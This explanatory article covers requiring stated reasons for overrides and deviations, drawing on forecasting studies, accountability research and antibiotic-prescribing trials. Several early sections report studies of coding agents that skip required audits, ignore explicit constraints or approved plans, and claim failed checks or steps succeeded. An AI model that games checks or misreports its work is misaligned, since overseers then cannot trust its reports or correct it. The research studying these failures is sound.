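# Requiring Stated Reasons When Humans Override AI and When AI Deviates from Instructions

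## What it means to require a reason for an override

A reason requirement is a rule that anyone who departs from a recommendation or an instruction must record why. Organisations apply it when software proposes a number, a diagnosis or a risk score and a person can change it. It can also apply when a person gives an AI system a task and the system does something else.

Demand planners estimate how much of a product customers will buy. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) imagine a planner whose software predicts sales of 600 units. The planner overrides this forecast with 650, and customers then buy 580. The software's forecast was off by 20 units and the planner's by 70. In three of the four British-based companies whose forecasts Fildes and Goodwin studied, more than a third of upward adjustments were, like this one, in the wrong direction. If the planner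 recorded no reason, a manager reviewing the forecast later cannot tell whether the planner added the 50 units because of a promotion that then flopped or out of a habit of adjusting forecasts.

The AI case involves coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, had such agents build working applications from design mockups. The instructions required agents to audit each page by re-reading its description, going back through the design file, reopening the image and searching the code for every named element. In 73.0% of runs, the agents skipped this audit. In 8.3%, a check failed and the agent then reported that it had passed. One agent building a job board ran a verification script that stopped because a download tool was missing, but the agent's closing message still reported successful login and page checks.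 The instructions required a code comment explaining any assumption about an ambiguous requirement, but no similar explanation when an agent left out a step.

### Terms

- Human override: a person's decision to replace or change what a model recommended.
- AI deviation: an AI system's departure from an instruction, plan or rule that someone gave it, including refusal and partial completion.
- Default: what happens if nobody intervenes, usually the model's recommendation or the instruction as given.
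- Reason requirement: a rule that an override or deviation must come with a recorded reason.
- Reason log: the stored record of overrides, deviations, their stated reasons and, where known, their outcomes.

AI deviation includes departing from a plan the user expected the agent to follow, as well as disobeying a direct order. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, drew 6,623 accounts of delegation gone wrong from Reddit posts. In 13.0% of them the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in another 11.5% it left an expected plan or course of action. Complaints on Reddit cannot show how often this happens, as the researchers acknowledge, but session logs come closer. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected what the agent did.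 In 38.33% of these the agent had broken an explicit constraint, for instance by turning a minimal database change into a full migration. That count omits departures that no developer noticed.

Developers also leave standing instructions in files that agents load at the start of every session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 6,541 agent-written code changes against such files. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance was sharply split between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they essentially never followed. If agents had to give a reason each time they ignored one of the latter, the log would probably fill with identical entries, which would at least show the developer that the instruction needs rewriting.

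A deviation is not necessarily a fault. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent selecting marketing contacts excluded three people whose records showed consent but no consent date, applying a stricter standard than its instructions set. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) sorts deviations into harmful, justified and strategic ones. Its agents play a game in which some players are secretly werewolves. The system stores an estimate of who the werewolves are and flags any vote that goes against it. A werewolf that votes against its own teammate to look innocent makes a strategic deviation. The stored estimate serves as the default, and without it the system could not identify a vote as a deviation. For the same reason, a log of forecast changes has to include the original forecast of 600 as well as the changed forecast of 650.

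### Three practices that resemble it

Requiring a reason for an override is different from having a system explain its own recommendation, which many systems do. If software explains why it predicts 600 units, a planner who changes the forecast to 650 must still explain the change. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists the two as separate measures. It reports that documenting reasons for adjustments can reduce gratuitous ones, and that explaining the statistical forecast helped in one study when the sales series had a simple pattern. However, in the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when explanations came with them. Much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

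A stated reason, in the sense used here, comes from whoever departs from the default. In *JudgeCast* (2026), a language model corrects a base forecast and must return a number and a rationale for each correction. The model overrides the forecast, so its rationale is a stated reason. The system can also retrieve rationales from past cases when it sizes new corrections, so the stored cases act as a small reason log.

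Approval by a second person is also different from requiring a reason, because it adds a second name to a decision but may leave no account of why anyone made it. Fildes and Goodwin sat in on meetings where managers discussed and approved forecast adjustments. One pharmaceutical company held 17 of these a month, taking about 80 person-hours. A consultant told them that participants tend to adjust the forecasts that come up early and, as they tire, approve the later ones with little scrutiny. With AI agents, approval can also come too early. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) separates systems in which people can override an output from systems in which certain actions wait for human judgment. An organisation can run either kind with or without written reasons.

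The third look-alike is a record that an override happened, without the reason for it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats six log fields as mandatory (the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags), none of which is a reason. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a design for AI advice to doctors, also stores whether the doctor accepted, modified or rejected the advice, what the doctor did instead and how the patient fared. With enough cases, such a record would help a hospital judge whether its doctors' overrides help, but it would not show whether a doctor whose override succeeded knew something or was lucky. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026) recommends that newsrooms record "when and why" human judgment diverges from AI suggestions.

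*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of requiring written reasons. Students on a data science course each drafted a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One group only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another also had to write why. The students who only chose adopted 65% of the flawed suggestions, and those who wrote reasons adopted 41%. Uptake of sound suggestions did not fall (81% without reasons, 86% with them). The study is modest, with 129 students, but the gap is large. However, students had to justify acceptances too, whereas the usual rule requires reasons only for overrides, which makes agreeing with the model less work than overriding it.

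### Origin and claimed benefits

The rule that people must give a reason for an override comes from business forecasting. A handbook of forecasting principles, published by forty researchers in 2001, recommends asking experts to justify their forecasts in writing. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against your better judgment?*, cite an experiment by Goodwin in which written justification cut unnecessary adjustments from 85% to 35%. They advise planners, "Don't adjust without an explicit, recorded reason." Of the 120 forecasters they surveyed, 68.8% said they documented their reasons, but in the companies the two researchers visited, many of those reasons were in unintelligible shorthand.

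Forecasters wanted accuracy, which here means better final decisions. Fewer overrides don't show that decisions improved, because a form that deters bad overrides may also deter good ones. In the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points, and large adjustments tended to help more than small ones. A ban on adjusting would have lost that improvement. A fair test compares outcomes with and without the rule, counting both the useful departures it discourages and the harmful ones it prevents. The same test applies to AI deviations, some of which improve on a poor instruction.

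Accountability means that someone can be asked to answer for a decision. It requires naming the person responsible and having a reader with the standing to question them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies on how people should supervise government algorithms by exercising judgment when the algorithm makes a particular prediction. Green argues that people cannot reliably do this, and that the policies let vendors and agencies shift responsibility to front-line staff. A reason log could make that worse by documenting every departure by a caseworker and nothing about the agency that bought the tool. The practitioner survey in *Accountability Capture* (2025) also found signs that record-keeping changes the behaviour of the people recorded, for better and for worse. A log provides accountability only if somebody uses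 it to question the person responsible for a decision.

Detectability means that bad-faith deviations are easier to tell from honest ones. A deviation is in bad faith when its author conceals its purpose by giving a false reason or none. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists motives for adjusting a forecast that have little to do with predicting sales, including showing competence, hedging and sandbagging (keeping expectations low so that results look good). In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 57% of respondents reported that senior management changed their forecasts, in 29% of cases without consulting them. People are unlikely to admit to a motive like sandbagging on a form, so a reader has to compare the stated reason with something else, such as later events or the same person's reasons in other cases. To test whether stated reasons improve detectability, one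 could give reviewers a set of decisions with and without the reasons, then compare how many bad-faith cases they identify and how many honest ones they mistake for bad faith.

### Differences between the two directions

Writing a reason takes a person time. The retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study had four forecasters, who handled more than 26,000 forecasts a week and adjusted about 8% of them. That is roughly 520 adjustments per person per week, and at a minute per reason, writing them would take each forecaster more than a working day. This burden may help the rule serve its purpose by discouraging adjustments that hardly seem worth the trouble. An AI system can produce text with almost no effort. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, the agent generated 108 passages over thirty runs explaining why it would not use doubtful customer records. The effort of writing reasons is therefore unlikely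 to filter out frivolous AI deviations, and the burden shifts to whoever has to read them.

AI agents can produce text easily, but they don't always disclose relevant facts. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes agents that can answer questions about their work but omit from their routine reports the facts that would prompt a supervisor to ask.

The risk to whoever writes the reason also differs between people and AI agents. A planner who makes a large change and turns out to be wrong may have to answer to senior managers. Fildes and Goodwin suggest this may explain why large adjustments tend to rest on good information. An AI agent has no job or reputation of its own to protect, and the nearest equivalent is the way developers score and train it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator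 who credits a claim of success without checking it rewards the report rather than the work, and that training on such scores may reinforce unfaithful reporting.

AI systems vary a good deal in how often they disclose gaps in their work. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents reported the work as complete and named no gap in 52% of the steps they failed. Two Claude models disclosed gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model exceeded 37%. The problem was milder in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), where most of the 14 configurations never took a tempting shortcut in small coding tasks and then reported the job as done.

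The person or AI giving a reason also may not know the true one, and people have no clear advantage over AI here. Fildes and Goodwin recount how Bloomberg News attributed a rise in US Treasury bond prices to the capture of Saddam Hussein, then attributed a fall half an hour later to the same event. They argue that planners find explanations for random swings in sales just as readily. For AI, the legal paper *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) states that a model's plausible explanation of its reasoning "has no necessary connection with the truth". Unlike a planner's thinking, an agent's work does leave a log of commands and file changes. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports with such logs and found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Checking logs works well for establishing what an agent did, but it provides much weaker evidence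 of why.

Most of the controlled evidence on reason requirements concerns humans, and much of that concerns people departing from simple statistical models or written guidelines, not from modern AI. The experiment by Tao and colleagues is an exception because it used suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Forecasting* describes the research on adjustments as largely laboratory work. The studies of AI agents by Guo and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues measure how often agents depart from instructions or misreport their work, but none compares agents that must give a reason for a deviation with agents that don't have to.

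## How having to give a reason changes the decision to override

Requiring a reason can affect a forecast before anyone writes the reason down. A planner who is about to raise a forecast from 600 units to 650, knowing the change will need an explanation, may leave it at 600, or look at the sales figures again and settle on 620. The planner may also enter 650 as intended and type "promotion" as the reason, in which case the requirement adds a log entry but doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

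### Three routes to a different decision

The simplest way that requiring a reason changes the decision is by adding effort. The planner skips adjustments that don't seem worth the trouble of explaining. This happens even if nobody reads the reasons.

The effort of writing a reason improves accuracy only when the adjustments planners care least about are also the least helpful. That is plausible for changes of a few units. But planners also make adjustments for other purposes. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, an adjustment can signal that a manager has reviewed the forecast, and a manager who wants to send that signal will still fill in a text box. A well-founded override may even take longer to explain than a weak one, since describing a delayed shipment and two lost customers takes more writing than "seasonal".

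Expected scrutiny can change a decision only if someone will read the reason. A planner who expects questions from a manager has a motive to gather more information, anticipate objections and drop changes that would be hard to defend. The planner has to know about the reader before choosing a number, because a planner who finds out afterwards can only defend the choice. The reader's preferences also affect the decision. If a sales director likes high forecasts, planners will probably produce them and supply reasons to support them. Clinical trials have tested the effect of expected scrutiny by letting colleagues read doctors' written justifications.

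Having to write down a reason can also show a planner that the reason is weak. A hunch may feel like knowledge until the planner has to complete the sentence "I am adding 50 units because". The planner can then ask whether the reason rests on information the model lacks. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* retells a 1954 example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a statistical model predicts whether people will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should overrule the model, unless the model already includes that fact, in which case the correction counts it twice. A planner who adds 50 units for a promotion that the software has already allowed for makes the same mistake, and having to write the word "promotion" gives the planner a chance to notice.

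An experimenter could separate these effects by adding them one at a time. Before changing a forecast, one group of planners would click through an extra screen, another would write a reason that nobody else sees, and a third would write a reason for a manager to read. A study that only compares writing a reason with not writing one measures the combined effect.

### Counting what the rule gains and loses

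A simple identity keeps track of the result. Take all the overrides that people would have made without the rule. The rule deters D of them, and people keep the remaining K. Let g be the mean gain in accuracy, compared with the default, that the deterred overrides would have brought. It is negative if they would have made things worse. Let h be the mean improvement in the overrides that people keep, for instance because they thought harder about the number. Then:

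change in total accuracy = −D·g + K·h

Effort acts through −D·g, because it removes some overrides without improving the rest. Scrutiny and writing can act through either term, because a planner who reconsiders an override may drop it or refine it.

Suppose planners intend to make 100 adjustments and h is zero. Sixty are small, and each lowers accuracy by 1 point. Forty are large, and each raises accuracy by 5 points. Without a reason requirement, the total change is −60 + 200 = 140 points. The table compares two ways the requirement might reduce the number of adjustments.

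| | Small deterred | Large deterred | D | g | −D·g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 | 140 |
| Mostly small adjustments deterred | 45 | 5 | 50 | −0.4 | +20 | 160 |
| Equal numbers deterred | 20 | 20 | 40 | +2 | −80 | 60 |

The rule adds 20 points in one case and loses 80 in the other. A manager who tracked only the number of overrides might be equally pleased with both, because that number falls by half in one case and by 40% in the other. With these numbers, losing one large adjustment cancels the benefit of deterring five small ones.

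Better thinking could make up for the loss under the rule that deters 20 small and 20 large adjustments. Planners still make 60 adjustments under that rule, so these would have to improve by an average of about 1.33 points each to bring the total back to 140. Deterrence alone can raise the total to at most 200, if the rule removes every small adjustment and no large one. A higher total is possible only if the remaining adjustments also improve, which means h must be positive.

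The identity leaves out the time that people spend writing. It also leaves out overrides that nobody planned but somebody should have made.

### Goodwin's experiment

Paul Goodwin, a British forecasting researcher, tested the rule directly in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). His experiment used sales series with a regular pattern that foreseeable special events sometimes disturbed. In such series, the statistical forecast is reliable in ordinary periods and a good base to adjust from when a special event is coming. Earlier research had found that people change reliable forecasts unnecessarily and ignore the statistical forecast when it would be an ideal starting point.

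Goodwin tested three changes to how people adjust statistical forecasts. One made the statistical forecast the default, so forecasters had to ask explicitly to change it. Another required them to record a reason for any change. The last asked for the size of the adjustment ("+50") instead of a revised forecast ("650"). Making the forecast the default and requiring a reason both led people to make better use of the statistical forecast and improved accuracy, while asking for the size of the adjustment was less successful. *Forecasting* attributes the gain in accuracy to greater acceptance of the statistical forecast.

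In Goodwin's experiment, the g in the identity was probably negative, because many of the changes that the rule prevented would have made the forecasts worse. The design makes that likely, since a forecaster can add little when the regular pattern holds, and a large share of adjustments are noise. At a company whose planners mostly have information that the software lacks, the rule would have fewer bad adjustments to prevent and could prevent more good ones.

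It is also unclear how much the reasons themselves contributed. Forecasters who had to request a change but not explain it also became more accurate. Some of the benefit of a written reason may therefore come from the extra step, or from seeing the model's number treated as the default. If so, an organisation that cares only about accuracy could get part of the benefit from a confirmation button, though it would have no written reasons for anyone to use later.

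Goodwin and colleagues tried banning small adjustments in 2011. In the worked example, such a ban would raise the total from 140 to 200, but *Forecasting* reports that theirs failed to improve accuracy, as did guidance on when to adjust. Forecasters resisted both. One possible explanation for the ban's failure is that a planner who may not add 10 units can add 40 instead. A reason requirement still allows small changes if people explain them, which may also make it easier to accept.

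*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that participants in the 2011 experiment also kept acting on rumours about future sales, although the rumours gave only the direction of the change and were right just 62.5% of the time. Such rumours have some value, but they don't tell the planner how much to adjust the forecast. Requiring a written reason would be unlikely to filter them out, because they are specific, recent and unavailable to the model, and so look like good reasons to override it.

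Other measures are meant to improve h, the quality of the adjustments that people keep. *Forecasting* cites experiments in which people made better adjustments when they could consult a database of similar past events or when they broke the judgment into easier parts. Feedback on someone's biases over several recent periods may also help. Feedback on the latest outcome alone probably doesn't, because a single result is too noisy and people already pay too much attention to recent events. Asking for a reason doesn't provide any of this help by itself. A planner who writes "promotion" gains more if the software then shows how the last five promotions turned out.

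### What planners adjust in practice

Fildes and Goodwin's data from four companies show the kind of overrides that a reason requirement would have to influence. The companies adjusted an average of 75% of more than 60,000 forecasts. The share ranged from about 8% at the retailer to 91% at the food manufacturer, so the average evidently gives the retailer little weight.

Outside the retailer, adjustments reduced percentage error by an average of 3.6 points, but the effect varied greatly with their size and direction. Small adjustments, unlike large ones, made no material difference and sometimes did harm. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. If the three companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. Avoiding just half of the upward adjustments that went in the wrong direction would have improved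 accuracy by 7 points.

Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism. Planners seem to overestimate the effect of promotions and price cuts, and they absorb the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. They are more realistic when they lower a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin also checked whether planners had merely expected promotions to raise sales sooner than they did, and found no evidence of this.

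This limits what the added effort of writing a reason can achieve. The effort should deter small tweaks, which planners often make without much conviction, but small tweaks can't do much damage, so removing them saves time more than it reduces error. The damaging adjustments are the optimistic ones, and an optimistic planner already has a reason, believes it, and can name a colleague in marketing who agrees. For those adjustments, the rule works only if someone reads the reason and checks it, for example by asking how much the last promotion actually sold. A company could also require reasons only for upward changes, which would cut the paperwork and leave the more reliable downward changes alone.

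*Forecasting* summarises interviews and a survey in which practitioners explained why they adjust forecasts. Some wanted to apply their experience, allow for exceptional events or use confidential information that the forecast lacked. These motives can improve accuracy. Others wanted to take control of the forecasting process, reflect other people's expectations or correct biases they believed the forecast contained. These motives tend to do harm. A planner could, without lying, give a reason from the first group for most adjustments, such as experience of the customer.

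At the retailer, a written reason might have been especially useful. Upward adjustments there raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. The forecasters were estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, rather than how much customers would buy. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 to avoid running out, and still call the result a forecast. If they had written down "to avoid running out", a manager could have seen at once that this was a reason to order 550 units, not to predict that customers would buy 550. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, describe recent work by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov in which forecasters also overestimated sales because they failed to separate sales forecasts from demand plans.

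Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every forecast adjustment as the first step in eliminating changes in the wrong direction. Although 69% of the firms in their survey claimed to do this, none of the four companies they observed did it effectively, so their data cannot show whether giving reasons improves forecasts. The gap between the survey and the observations also suggests caution when an organisation reports having such a rule. If planners can satisfy the rule with two letters of shorthand, it requires almost no effort from them and gives readers nothing to question.

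It remains unclear whether people should override even newer forecasting software. Fildes and colleagues still call human judgment "a double-edged sword" because people are good at spotting disruptions that a model has missed but prone to seeing patterns that don't exist. Some developers now have a language model revise forecasts instead, as in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), which limits the model to changes backed by evidence.

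### Being accountable to a reader

Psychologists have studied the scrutiny route for decades in experiments on accountability. In the standard review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) found that people accountable for accuracy tend to process information more vigilantly and update their beliefs better. They also found cases in which accountability made no difference or lowered performance.

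The effect of accountability depends largely on whether people must answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). A reason requirement imposes process accountability, because the planner has to explain the 650 before anyone knows what customers will buy. A company that scores each planner's forecast errors at the end of the year imposes outcome accountability.

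Laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which people held accountable for their process were less likely to keep putting resources into a failing project, made better calibrated probability estimates and searched for information more thoroughly. One proposed explanation is that people who answer for results that depend partly on luck may become anxious and think rigidly, while people who answer for procedure feel safe as long as the procedure is defensible.

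Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what the evaluator considered a good procedure, so their safest course was to find an approach that almost anyone would accept. This made them more systematic and even-handed. Employees usually know which procedures their managers consider good, so they can choose a decision that fits and write the expected explanation, even when the established practice is poor.

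The tone of the demand may matter too. Patil and colleagues point out that changing a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into an order. Experimenters who imposed process accountability usually promised participants an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel valued, while those who imposed outcome accountability often just paid a bonus for good results. Some of the apparent benefit of explaining oneself could therefore come from being treated with respect, which a compulsory software field does little to convey.

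A much longer experiment favoured accountability for outcomes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people estimated the probability of geopolitical events, such as a North Korean long-range missile test before a given date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for accuracy, process or an equal mix of the two. Half of the process score came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as frequent updating and links to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of the written justifications, on a scale of one to five.

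In Chang and colleagues' study, people who knew that others would judge their explanations forecast somewhat less accurately than people judged on results. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the people who answered for process scored 0.330, those who answered for a mix of process and accuracy scored 0.297, and those who answered for accuracy alone scored 0.277.

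However, process accountability made forecasters' explanations more useful to others. Chang and colleagues measured this by tracking how often readers changed their own forecasts after reading a justification and whether the change brought them closer to the truth. An organisation may value better explanations enough to accept a small loss in accuracy, particularly if new planners learn from old entries in the log. The mixed condition kept some of both advantages, which supports checking results as well as reading reasons.

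The tournament is weaker evidence on whether requiring reasons beats having no accountability at all. A comparison group who answered to nobody scored much worse than a group who answered for accuracy (0.411 against 0.282), but Chang and colleagues caution that they did not randomly assign people to the comparison group. The forecasters also had no model recommendation to override. The experiment does support the claim that judging people only on their explanations is worse for accuracy than judging them on their results, at least when events are uncertain and people have months to learn. Most earlier laboratory studies used stable tasks and a single session.

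Accountability might also help with the opposite mistake, following a model when one should override it, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that prompted them to act. The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 among students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed the wrong recommendation 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. The aid still improved performance overall, as students with it averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 among those without it.

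A rule requiring reasons only for overrides would not have helped the students who followed bad advice, because they were not planning to override it. It would only have made disagreeing with the aid more work. When automation bias is the main danger, it makes more sense to require reasons for acceptances too, as in the experiment by Tao and colleagues.

It is less clear whether accountability reduces automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots experienced with automated flight systems in simulated airline-style cockpits, where they could make both kinds of mistake. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did perform better, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be both more careful and more likely to say they feel accountable. Overriding often means improvising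 when conditions change, and Chang and colleagues cite another flight simulation, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in which pilots did this better when held accountable for outcomes than when held accountable for process.

### When explaining makes the decision worse

Nothing guarantees that h is positive, because people who have to justify a choice may pick the option that is easiest to justify. Patil and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which pressure to justify procedures led people to use narrower strategies and to fall for the decoy effect. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals and makes that rival look better by comparison. Suppose a manager is choosing between a cheap supplier and a reliable one, and then receives an offer from a third supplier that is slightly less reliable than the reliable one and more expensive. The new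 offer should not affect the decision, but it lets the manager justify choosing the reliable supplier by saying that it beats another bidder on both price and reliability.

The audience for a reason can also distort the decision. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about the text of an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever information was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. A planner whose reasons go to the marketing department faces the same temptation, which would reinforce the optimism that spoils upward adjustments.

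Accountability for results can also lead to bad overrides. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people an explicit rule for a probability task. Those who were accountable for the accuracy of their judgments used the rule less because they tried to find something better. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. But when the rule is already about as good as anyone can do, trying to beat it leads to needless overrides. This is a reason to make people explain their overrides as well as hold them accountable for results, since having to explain might restrain those who try too hard to beat the model.

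A more basic problem with relying on written reasons is that planners readily explain random swings in sales. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, a planner attributes a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise. Customers had not stocked up before the previous year's price rise, but the planner keeps this explanation by saying that interest rates were high then and people were uncertain. Each step is reasonable, but the jump may still have been chance.

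A planner like this would always be able to give a reason, and might become more confident by writing it down. Hindsight adds to the problem by making past swings in sales look more predictable than they were. The effort of writing may still discourage a few adjustments, but the reasons given no longer help distinguish good adjustments from bad ones.

Stated reasons can also sway the people who read them. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes an experiment by Önkal and colleagues (2008) in which people preferred forecasts that a person had adjusted over purely statistical ones, especially when the adjusted forecasts came with a human explanation. A manager who approves the overrides with the most convincing reasons may therefore favor the planners who tell the best stories. The manager can judge a reason more easily when it states a checkable fact, such as the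 date of a promotion or the name of a customer who has placed an order, than when it interprets last month's graph.

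## Clinical trials of written justifications that colleagues can read

Accountable justification is a prompt in a patient's electronic record for a clinician to write a reason for an order, with a warning that colleagues will be able to read it. Psychologists have studied this kind of scrutiny in laboratories, and researchers have tested the prompt in ordinary medical work, in randomised trials covering tens of thousands of patient visits. In the two largest trials described here, clinicians departed from a written guideline, and no model made a recommendation. Two more recent trials involve an algorithm.

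### How the prompt works

Colds, bronchitis and most other acute respiratory infections in adults are viral. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for them anyway, although antibiotics don't work against viruses. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, argue that education will achieve little if doctors already know the guideline. They designed the prompt for doctors who know the guideline but don't follow it.

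If a doctor enters a diagnosis of acute bronchitis and orders an antibiotic, an alert appears with a short summary of the guideline for that diagnosis. To prescribe anyway, the doctor has to tick a box and type a reason into a text field, with no ready-made reasons to choose from. The doctor sees a notice that the text will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it. If the doctor leaves the field empty, the software enters "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the doctor cancels the order, nothing goes into the record. The alert does not appear for patients with certain other illnesses, such as heart failure, because the guideline may not apply to them.

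The parts of the prompt rely on different behavioural principles. The guideline summary conveys an injunctive norm, a statement of how people should behave, often from an authority. The notice about colleagues creates social accountability, since a doctor's peers can now judge the decision. The text field changes the default by requiring an explanation only for prescribing, when previously neither prescribing nor declining to prescribe needed one.

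Persell and colleagues give four reasons why people tend to stay with a default. They may take it as a recommendation, and staying with it saves effort. They may also treat it as a reference point, so that the drawbacks of any alternative feel like losses. Finally, people tend to regret a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act.

Because of the automatic line, a doctor can't skip the field without leaving a trace, and a blank entry probably looks worse to a colleague than a mediocre reason would.

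The prompt thus also includes a reminder of the guideline, and comparing the prompt with no prompt cannot separate the effect of that reminder from the effects of effort, expected scrutiny and the act of writing.

### The antibiotic trials

Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) first tried the prompt in a pilot with 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic, reported in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. They also tested two other measures. "Suggested alternatives" put a list of non-antibiotic treatments on the screen. "Peer comparison" was a monthly email telling clinicians whether they were among the lowest prescribers. Those who weren't received the message "You are not a top performer." The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of the eight possible combinations, from none of the measures to all three.

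For diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics, prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits in the year before the pilot to 5.2% during it, but it also fell among clinicians who received none of the measures. The odds ratio for justification was 0.98, where 1 means no difference, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 2.29 is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

Participants most likely changed because researchers were watching them. All of them had taken a short course on the guidelines, received payment for taking part and knew that someone was counting their prescriptions. Ten doctors at the same clinic who did not take part changed much less, from 35.3% to 28.6%. Few unnecessary prescriptions remained in any group of participants, which left the prompt little to improve. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about the prompt, but it supports the idea behind it, that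 people depart from a guideline less often when they expect someone to look.

The full trial, BEARI, tested the same three measures for 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Its results appeared in 2016. This time the researchers randomised whole practices, so that clinicians would not influence colleagues in a different group. Every clinician received education on the guidelines. The table gives the share of visits for colds, bronchitis and flu at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic. The last column compares each group's change with that of the control practices.

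| Group | Start | Month 18 | Change relative to controls, in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | n/a |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

Prescribing fell by about 18 points in practices that required justification and by 11 points in control practices, which used none of the measures, so the effect of justification was about 7 points. A hospital that introduced the prompt everywhere and compared prescribing before and after would have attributed the full 18-point drop to it. An effect of 7 points is still large relative to the control practices' final rate of 13.1%.

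It is less clear how much of the effect came from writing a reason. The alert that required a justification also interrupted clinicians and reminded them of the guideline, while control practices saw no alert. The suggested alternatives provide a rough check, because they also appeared on the screen during the visit but required no reason. Their estimated effect was 5.0 points, with an interval that just includes zero, compared with 7.0 points for justification. That difference is too small to show that requiring a reason had an effect of its own.

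Clinicians could also have avoided the alert by changing the diagnosis. A doctor who wants to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold can record sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. The false statement would then be in the diagnosis and the log would contain no departure, so reviewing the stated reasons could not detect bad faith. Persell and colleagues looked for such a shift in the pilot and found none. Evasion would have lowered the share of respiratory visits with diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics, but that share was 26.0% in the year before the pilot and 28.7% during it.

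### After the prompts stopped

The BEARI researchers kept counting prescriptions for a year after they ended the measures. According to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, the prescribing rate in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over that year. In the control practices it kept falling, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The rate in the peer comparison group rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed significantly below the control rate.

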